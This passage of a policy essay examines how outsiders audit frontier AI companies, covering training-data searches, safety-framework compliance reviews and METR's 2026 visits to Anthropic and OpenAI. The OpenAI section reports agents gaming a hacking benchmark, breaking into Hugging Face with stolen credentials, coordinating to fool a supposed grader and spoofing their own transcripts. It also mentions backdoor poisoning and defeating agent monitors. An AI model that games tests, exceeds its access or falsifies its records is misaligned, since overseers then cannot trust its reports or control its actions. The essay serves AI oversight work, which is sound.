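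The reason for the deletion is also unclear. OpenAI first said it deleted the datasets because it no longer used them, then withdrew that explanation in 2025 and claimed its reasons were covered by attorney-client privilege, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again* (2025). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had given up the privilege, but the ruling was not final. Wang had already ordered the company to hand over Slack messages and emails about deleting LibGen material, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025).

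A log written as the deletions happened would have prevented much of this argument. It would record what the company deleted, when, why and who approved it.

Keeping everything is a poor alternative. In May 2025, an order in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (Wang, 2025) required OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. The two sides agreed to end that duty in October. A developer could instead keep a hash of each deleted file, a short code computed from the file's contents. An auditor with a copy of a pirated book could then compute its hash and check for a match. But changing a single character changes the hash, so this works only for exact copies.

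### Searching and sampling

If one in a million documents in a training set of 10 billion contains usable instructions for something dangerous, the set has 10,000 dangerous documents. An auditor who reads a random sample of 10,000 documents has a (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%, chance of finding none of them. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to read about three million. At a minute each, that would take one person 50,000 hours, or roughly 25 years of work, and would turn up about three of the 10,000 dangerous documents.

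In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that only about 250 planted documents could give a model a backdoor, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion.

An auditor therefore has to search as well as sample. A program that catches 90% of the dangerous documents and wrongly flags one harmless document in 1,000 would flag 9,000 dangerous documents and about 10 million harmless ones. A slower, more careful program could then check the flagged documents, and might keep 95% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the harmless ones. That would leave 8,550 dangerous documents among about 100,000 harmless ones, so a random sample of 300 would include about 24 dangerous ones. Reviewers could read the sample in a day or two and learn what sort of material got past the company's filter.

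To estimate how many dangerous documents the two programs missed, the auditor could plant 1,000 others in a copy of the data before the search. If the programs found 855 of them, the 8,550 real dangerous documents they found would suggest a total of about 10,000, of which they missed about 1,450. The real total could be higher, since planted documents may be easier to find than real ones. Sampling would be almost useless for this, because the missed documents are only about one in seven million of all the documents in the data.

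Crawl logs help because dangerous material tends to cluster on certain sites. If half of the 10,000 dangerous documents came from a group of chemistry and biology sites with 10 million pages in total, one page in 2,000 on those sites would be dangerous. A random sample of 10,000 of their pages would include at least one dangerous page more than 99% of the time.

In 2023, researchers at Stanford used targeted searching to confirm more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, an open collection of over five billion links to images. They relied largely on comparing images in the collection with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, and would have been very unlikely to find the abuse images by browsing at random.

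Random samples are still the best way to measure how often common content appears. If 3% of 10,000 randomly chosen documents contain a phone number, the true share in the dataset is probably within about a third of a percentage point of that. Samples can also reveal a common problem that nobody thought to search for. Under the court protocol in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, OpenAI drew two samples of chat logs, each with five million rows, and then ran keyword searches across both.

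### What developers object to

Nobody can read hundreds of terabytes of data, so most of the work is searching. Company engineers can run the searches while the auditor chooses the terms and plants the test documents. OpenAI said in 2024 that it could not easily identify the content the newspapers wanted, which may have been true of data it had never organised for that kind of search. A law could require developers to keep new datasets searchable from the start, which would probably cost less than adding a search system later.

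Privacy is a more serious objection. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) described the order for 20 million chats as "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a US district court. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the court accepted the transfer because the sample was far smaller than the tens of billions of existing logs, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a protective order limited who could see the data. An audit can expose people less, because the data never has to leave the company and many searches need to return only a count. The auditor should still approve any redaction rules before the company applies them, or the result may be another 19 billion redactions. People who confide in a chatbot may also mind a government official reading their words more than a private auditor, so government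 inspectors have good reason to use only counts where possible.

A developer's mix of sources and its filtering rules are also trade secrets, and courts have found ways to protect them. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes one court that ordered an AI developer to produce training data but sealed the data's size and technical specifications and required a security plan against cyber breaches. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information only to some members of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Working this way is slower, as the newspapers found in San Francisco.

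Copyright probably gives developers their strongest reason to resist audits of their training data. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for training Claude on pirated books (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). In the New York case against OpenAI, publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling in November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). The Justice Department has sided with OpenAI, arguing that training on such works is fair use (Boston 25 News, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*). Until the courts settle the question, any audit report that lists a developer's sources could help someone sue the developer.

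Legislators could bar the use of audit reports in copyright suits but still let plaintiffs get the underlying data through the courts. Authors would lose nothing they have today, though they would have reason to be angry if an inspector knew about a pirated library and kept quiet. Developers would still be tempted to delete records, because plaintiffs could demand any that were kept for the auditor. A duty to keep records would therefore need a heavy penalty for missing ones, since a company facing a $1.5 billion claim might otherwise find it cheaper to delete them.

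## Examining whether safety procedures are followed

Red-teaming results and data filters make a model safer only if the company acts on them. Its safety framework sets out how it will do so. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, counted 12 companies that had published a framework by May 2025. In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company keeps to its framework. An adequacy review covers whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, can control the risk. Checking compliance with even one promise takes a fair amount of investigation, although it sounds easier than judging adequacy.

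### Tracing one promise

A company might promise to have red-teamers test the filter that blocks dangerous requests before it releases any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. To check whether a release kept that promise, an auditor starts with the version of the company's safety framework in force that day, because companies revise these documents. In *joanv's shortform*, the forum user joanv noted that Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, the same day it updated its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The timing may have been a coincidence. Outsiders cannot tell which version of the policy governed the decision, but someone with the approval record probably could.

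Next, the auditor breaks the promise into controls, which are steps that either happened or did not. For the filter, these might be writing a test plan and a test report, getting approval from someone outside the product team, logging exceptions, and holding the release until after the test and approval.

The test may have covered less than the company promised. In April, Anthropic amended its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, three days after publishing it, to clarify that red-teamers had tested one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. A checklist that recorded only whether monitoring had been tested might not have shown the difference. The auditor also has to confirm that customers got the filter and model that the testers attacked. Comparing the hashes of the tested and released files would settle this for the model, but Brundage and colleagues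 point out that relaxing a filter's threshold or routing some users to a different model can change the risk even if the model stays the same.

The sign-off should include a name, a date and a list of what the person had read. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) is about auditors on the company's own staff, but its advice suits outsiders too. It suggests reading unredacted board and committee minutes to find releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. It also suggests looking for occasions when the framework stopped or changed a decision. If there are none after several years, the company may have been careful throughout, or nobody may have treated the framework as binding.

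An empty exception log is just as ambiguous, because staff may have agreed to exceptions in a chat without logging them. The auditor can compare the log with emails, request tickets and messages from the days before the release, when staff are probably most tempted to skip a step.

Reviewers also need to compare dates. Suppose red-teamers finished the test on 12 March, the head of safety signed on 14 March and the model launched publicly on 20 March. If server logs show that a business partner had been using the model since 10 March, the company broke its promise to test before release, unless "release" means only a public launch. That promise doesn't require the model to pass, so if the red-teamers broke the filter in an hour and the company released the model anyway, it kept its promise. A compliance reviewer should still report the result, though judging it a failure would require an adequacy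 review.

Homewood and colleagues describe reviewers testing a random selection of controls. Sampling makes more sense for monitoring alerts, which can run into the thousands, than for releases. If a company made 20 releases in a year and broke its promise on two, an auditor who checked five at random would miss both about 55% of the time. Twenty releases are few enough to check in full.

### Four kinds of information

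Companies are readier to share some of these records than others. Homewood and colleagues sort them into structural, procedural, operational and technical information.

Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describes how the company intends to govern itself. Without it, the auditor cannot work out who had the authority to approve the release. Most of it is not very sensitive, so a company has little reason to withhold it, but an audit that uses nothing else can only establish what the company intended.

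Procedural information, such as process documents and approval emails, describes the steps that are supposed to turn the policy into practice. An auditor without it can compare the company's conduct only with a broad promise, and cannot judge whether following the steps would have kept that promise. Procedural records can be useful by themselves. Gomez and colleagues describe how METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous, and made recommendations without access to the model's weights.

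To learn whether staff follow safety procedures, the auditor needs operational information such as interviews, incident records, and walkthroughs in which the auditor watches a task from start to finish. Gomez and colleagues cite audits of Boeing's 737 MAX, which found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures, a failure that an auditor would have missed by reading only the procedures.

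Technical information includes test results, system logs and the model itself. Without it, an auditor has to take the company's word that its safeguards work. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents before its 2017 data breach, but it left known security flaws unpatched and intruders exploited them. Technical information is also the most dangerous kind to share, since stolen weights or details of a safeguard could help an attacker.

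### What each assurance level supports

How far anyone should rely on an audit depends on how much the auditor sees and for how long. The table shows the four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) that Brundage and colleagues propose. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time | Main access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policy and documents | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
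| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of logs, release checklists, interviews across teams | Negligence, cherry-picked results, broken procedures in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any decision, continuous monitoring | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
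| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if companies and governments soon invested heavily.

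Checking the promise about the filter requires AAL-2. At AAL-1, the auditor might notice a missing test report but would largely have to trust an existing one. At AAL-2, the auditor can rerun some of the tests and ask staff how they made the decision. Brundage and colleagues' sample finding for this level is that the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". Even that finding depends on the company not actively deceiving the auditor.

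For the biggest companies, cost is a weak reason to stop at AAL-1. Even several million dollars a year would be well under 1% of the AI budget of a developer in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act. Time from skilled auditors and the company's own safety staff is probably scarcer than money.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Brundage and colleagues count METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report among the earliest AAL-1 audits. METR completed three such reviews between October 2025 and May 2026. The reviews focused more on Anthropic's arguments about risk than on whether it followed its framework, but an auditor would use many of the same methods for both.

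METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little sabotage risk, meaning the risk that the models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) described its own report as practice for duties it might later take on under its framework. METR saw that report without redactions, a draft of the company's internal review and sample data from its alignment tests. It also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that no training had quietly reduced an ability METR was trying to assess.

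In one answer, Anthropic indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Companies can be honestly mistaken about what their own records contain, so auditors have good reason to ask for the records.

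METR agreed that the risk was very low, although it thought Opus 4 could be reasoning about harmful aims in ways that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. An earlier version of its review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic changed its report in response. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer model, and it had to accept many other claims in good faith.

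METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw the five passages Anthropic had redacted and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main objections were that the model might have recognised the alignment tests and that Anthropic had little evidence to set an upper limit on what the model could do.

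Access to private information did not always make METR more confident. Anthropic told METR about flaws in an experiment that tested whether the model could carry out a hidden task, and said the model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. METR became slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the other experiments.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) followed in May and was the most critical. In the section under review, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating scientific research, using AI research as an early indicator for other fields. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

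The survey asked 16 people whether Opus 4.6, with modest extra tooling, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. The lowest option on the form was a less than 50% chance, so 16 people who each put the odds at 40% would have produced the same result.

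METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had read only summaries of those conversations. Requestioning just the people who gave worrying answers can only lower the number of such answers, much as rerunning just the tests a model fails can only raise its score. Going back to all 16 would have been fairer and taken little effort. METR also objected that AI could speed up AI research dangerously without fully automating it, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

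Even so, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report of the model substantially automating a risky field of science. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. METR had also said in March that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use. An auditor who has to judge a model before release does not have that record, so the company's own evidence would have to be much better.

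Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews but did not use it. METR hopes to limit the company to redactions in future. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its governing bodies, can also request an outside review, but had not done so when the August 2026 risk report came out, according to thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Internal models, security and incident records

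A promise about releases does not cover models that only the company's staff use. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may find the main product well controlled and miss a riskier research model, or an internal tool with wider permissions than customers get. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A compliance reviewer would ask for a list of every model staff can use, with the date they first used it, what it can access, and how much of its activity the company monitors. In March, METR recommended that Anthropic raise its monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, from 10% to nearly 100%. Computing records would help the reviewer check that the list is complete.

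Auditors need to examine security just as broadly, because a company may protect its public product well but its training systems badly. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken secrets about AI research from at least two frontier developers. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the filter that the red-teamers tested. Companies do hire outsiders to certify their information security, and Anthropic is certified under the international standard ISO 27001. In December 2025, however, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone outside the companies was checking compliance with safety frameworks.

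Auditors can easily test some security claims. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's test machines both turned out to be less isolated than the companies believed, so an auditor should try to reach the internet from such a machine rather than rely only on a network diagram.

Auditors can use incident records to check whether a company responds to incidents as it promised. Gomez and colleagues give a sample audit finding in which a company had deleted key data under its normal retention rules before anyone investigated the incident. An auditor would want the company to keep the logs of flagged sessions for longer. The completeness of the records also depends on how thoroughly people look for incidents. In October 2025, METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, so that its statements that it had found nothing concerning would be more convincing.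 Nine months later, Anthropic searched its test transcripts and found break-ins going back to April.

### Private interviews with staff

Staff often know which safety steps people skip. Homewood and colleagues note that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior managers. But they may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation, doubt that anything will change, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. They may have a financial reason to stay quiet too, since a successful release can make a whole workforce richer.

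An auditor can help by choosing whom to interview, seeing them alone and keeping their names out of anything the company reads. But if four people built a filter, their manager can probably guess who criticised it. Staff therefore also need legal protection, including a ban on punishing anyone for what they tell an auditor and a clear statement that confidentiality agreements do not forbid them from speaking to one. The protection has to cover conversations with private auditors, since most American plans would have them do the audits. Without this protection, employees who remember OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 have good reason to say little.

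During its first Anthropic review, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, so that it could look for misrepresentations. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR completed only one interview before it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is very little evidence. METR also asked about whistleblowing, and Anthropic said it had received no reports of anyone breaking its framework's rules on sabotage risk.

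### When the paperwork is in order

Checking procedures can reward good record-keeping more than safety. Staff who know that auditors count forms will fill them in, and Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record. OpenAI's handling of the alert of 27 June is a difficult case for compliance reviews, because a reviewer with a list of controls might have ticked every one.

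Vague promises make compliance harder to review. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, which Anthropic could not break whether or not it sought that input. A company that promises something precise can fail a review, so a compliance review by itself may be hardest on the companies that make the clearest commitments. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies replace optional clauses with if-then commitments, which name the event that triggers an action, and that reviewers list the commitments that are too loose to check. The published findings should include that list, because otherwise a company with no checkable commitments would appear fully compliant.

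Reviewers can also grade how well a process works, not just whether it exists. Homewood and colleagues apply a five-step scale to a promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous abilities. A company that did little or no forecasting would score lowest, and it would move up by forecasting regularly, using the forecasts in its decisions and tracking their accuracy. A company's track record is harder to fake than a completed form, but this kind of review costs more and can favour endless improvement of a process over a single repair.

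Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own tests instead of confirming the company's, and widen the audit when something looked wrong. Auditors would register their criteria for success in advance. An oversight body could check the auditors by having a second team repeat an audit with the same access. Any certificate would lapse when the company made a major change to the model or its safeguards.

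Auditors can also start with events and work back to the procedures. They could pick a few dozen alerts and find out who judged each one, what that person knew and whether anyone disagreed. For the 27 June alert, they would have had to ask why the on-call staff thought it was safe to carry on, which a list of completed steps would not have shown.

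## What outside evaluators found inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers spent six days inside OpenAI studying the Hugging Face incident. The questions OpenAI had agreed to did not include why the on-call staff let the test continue after the June alert. Between August and October, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. These two visits, both by invitation, are the closest thing so far to a trial of on-site inspection at a frontier developer.

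### Six days at OpenAI

The three researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the evidence. On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together, whether they hid their actions and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself encouraged those actions.

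OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. That left out the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and their break-in to more of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. The researchers agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. They also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. They could therefore explain what the agents did during one week in July, but say little about whether OpenAI would prevent a similar incident.

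The visit was supposed to last two days. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, a sensible way to find attackers but a poor way to learn what else the agents had been doing. In their drafts, the researchers raised questions about the data, and OpenAI invited them back for two more visits in August. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and they had talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

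The extra visits also cleared up a misunderstanding. The word "PHASEONE" appeared often in the agents' messages, and the researchers at first thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had been handing out work to hundreds of others.

METR could ask OpenAI for data but could not collect it directly from the company's systems. It also could not question the internal prototype, which made up about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

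### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI had said that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, but METR found a stranger motive. ExploitGym asks an agent to break into software through a particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because nobody can break in through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how the test generated its flags, which let them produce the right flag for any task.

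The agents did not simply hand in the flags, because they believed a scoring program would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag the wrong way. OpenAI had never set up such a check, but about 1,200 agents that it had meant to isolate from one another ended up on the board trying to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

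The difference affects which fix is likely to work. Hiding the answer key better would do little about agents that can already generate the answers, but removing the impossible tasks might help a good deal. OpenAI may well have worked this out by itself. Its technical report, published the same day, drew partly on METR's investigation.

METR's most important finding for future inspectors is that agents can falsify their own transcripts. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their records. Some of them developed a method, which others copied, of making the transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. These cases were all small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have returned "REAL" but returned "SPOOFTEST", but METR could not rule out subtler ones. An auditor who relies on transcripts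 should compare a sample of them with a second record that the agents cannot access.

### Using AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the researchers had agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One agent missed a large amount of the data behind a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.

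Sol's summaries also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, and Sol's write-up did not make the deception clear. Sol had also supplied about 5% of the attackers. METR did not catch Sol lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

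METR said it could not have done a similar investigation in the same time without AI, and government inspectors would face the same volume of material. Inspectors could use another developer's model so that Sol does not review its own conduct, but the company under inspection would then have to send its transcripts outside the company or allow a competitor's model onto its systems.

Outside evaluators need less time and fewer people when the question is narrow. METR's *Updates* lists two examples. In one, published in March, one METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In the other, published on 22 October, one person from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found several new vulnerabilities.

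### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's longest visit examined the speed of Anthropic's research. If AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. METR staff studied this from 12 August to 29 October, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic shared figures on each stage of training and the computing power it used, test scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for future models. METR also interviewed the staff responsible. METR is funded by donations and accepts no fee for such work, though developers give it access and free use of their models, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

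Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the evidence is a narrower calculation based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

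Outsiders could already have come fairly close to this number, since Anthropic had published an acceleration of 1.7 times, which is well inside METR's interval. That figure came from the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these, called Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

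METR learned more about the cause from the visit. It was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but it called that number very uncertain. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have reached only about 1.2 times its earlier level without AI's help.

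Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. If AI made 55% of the research work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, research overall would go only about twice as fast. In May METR had criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey of 16 employees, but this time it had other data to compare with staff's beliefs.

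METR listed ways its estimate could be wrong. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates may have risen again recently. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it had little confidence in this because its view of several bottlenecks changed as it received more detailed information. If the visit had been shorter, METR might have ended it with one of the views it later dropped.

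The public can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, the evidence seems to have changed the views of some well-informed people. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. thezvi was not surprised, because about six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

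### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic reported on its research speed in its August risk report, which had a public and a private version. METR's judgement that the public version understated the acceleration depended on small but important differences. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

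The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess at the time, so calling it false would be unfair. But readers did not learn how close the estimate was to two, or that Anthropic thought the true figure might already have passed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

That difference matters because Anthropic's framework has an early-warning threshold for this risk. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the models it had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In November, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and Anthropic's framework that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to this threshold among the changes since the previous report. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible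 for the framework, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its framework.

An auditor could have found the difference in wording by comparing the two versions, which is one good reason for a law to grant access to unredacted documents, as the FRONTIER Act would. Checking whether Anthropic's private estimate was right also requires the underlying data, which METR did not have for every part of the risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they described their review as relatively lightweight.

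### From visits to permanent desks

On 12 September, while METR was working at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we ..." so that safety work could catch up. He also called for leading developers to embed outside evaluators more permanently, and named METR as a suitable organisation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he supported independent evaluators with employee-like access. The Indian Express reported that Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI also backed the call for a slowdown, but that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it.

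Anthropic carried out its part in October, when it embedded six METR employees. McCandlish said that the study of Anthropic's research speed was separate and had begun well before. None of the reports METR had published by 5 November came from the embedded team, so the evidence from 2026 is about visits. An embedded evaluator ought to learn of an alert while staff are still deciding how to respond, whereas the visitors to OpenAI could only reconstruct events weeks later. But nobody has yet published a case in which an embedded evaluator did so.

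OpenAI's arrangements were more limited. METR and Redwood visited for a set task and a fixed period, and Altman supported embedding only in principle. The external auditor that OpenAI has agreed to hire by 31 December under the White House accord might also make only a short visit.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. OpenAI says the dismissals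 "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to brief an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people who criticise it. The public has no way to tell how true each account is, because OpenAI conducted the investigation itself.

Evaluators have reason to worry about the dismissals, whoever is right. METR's work at OpenAI in the summer depended partly on conversations with nine researchers, whom it described as forthcoming. After the dismissals, a researcher might reasonably consult a lawyer before answering an evaluator's question. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

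A clearer agreement could have prevented some of this. Before an evaluator arrives, the company could put in writing which subjects staff may discuss and how they should pass on documents. It could still punish someone who gave secrets to a competitor or a journalist, but an employee who stayed within the written terms would be safe. Staff would have stronger protection if a government inspector had a legal right to question them, because their employer would find it harder to call a truthful answer a breach of trust.

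### What invited access cannot test

Both companies let outsiders in voluntarily, and each had something to gain. METR's finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research supported Amodei's existing argument for a slowdown. A developer that expected an embarrassing result could choose not to invite anyone. METR wrote that its OpenAI investigation might make developers less willing to call in outsiders after serious incidents. It said this concern affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions.

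Because the evaluators' access depended on the companies' consent, concealment is also hard to rule out. OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction, but OpenAI's staff had collected them. No evaluator at either company could copy the logs without asking.

The work also involved few people. Three went into OpenAI to study the incident, and six are now embedded at Anthropic. METR did nearly all of it, so it is hard to separate the value of access from METR's skill. A less experienced team with the same access might have learned much less.

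No government took part in any of these visits, so they cannot show how a company would behave if it wanted to refuse, or how well officials would understand what they read. They also give no example of what should follow a bad finding. When METR judged that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold, the response was up to Anthropic. METR also had to tell the government what it had found at OpenAI. Its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about the incident to the Senate on 30 September, five weeks after METR published its findings.

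## What resident inspectors have achieved in other industries

Every operating nuclear power plant in the United States has at least two government inspectors who work there full time, and federal examiners have worked inside the largest banks for decades. These inspectors have the legal powers that METR lacked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Studies of inspection at banks and ordinary workplaces have found mostly good effects, but inspectors with full access have also missed or tolerated very serious problems.

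### Inside a nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) launched its resident inspector programme in 1978, a year before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. By December 2022 it had about 150 residents, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. Some come from the Navy's nuclear programme or the industry, and others straight from college. All must pass an examination by a board of at least three people and take a refresher course on their type of reactor every three years. The NRC generally assigns two residents to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three.

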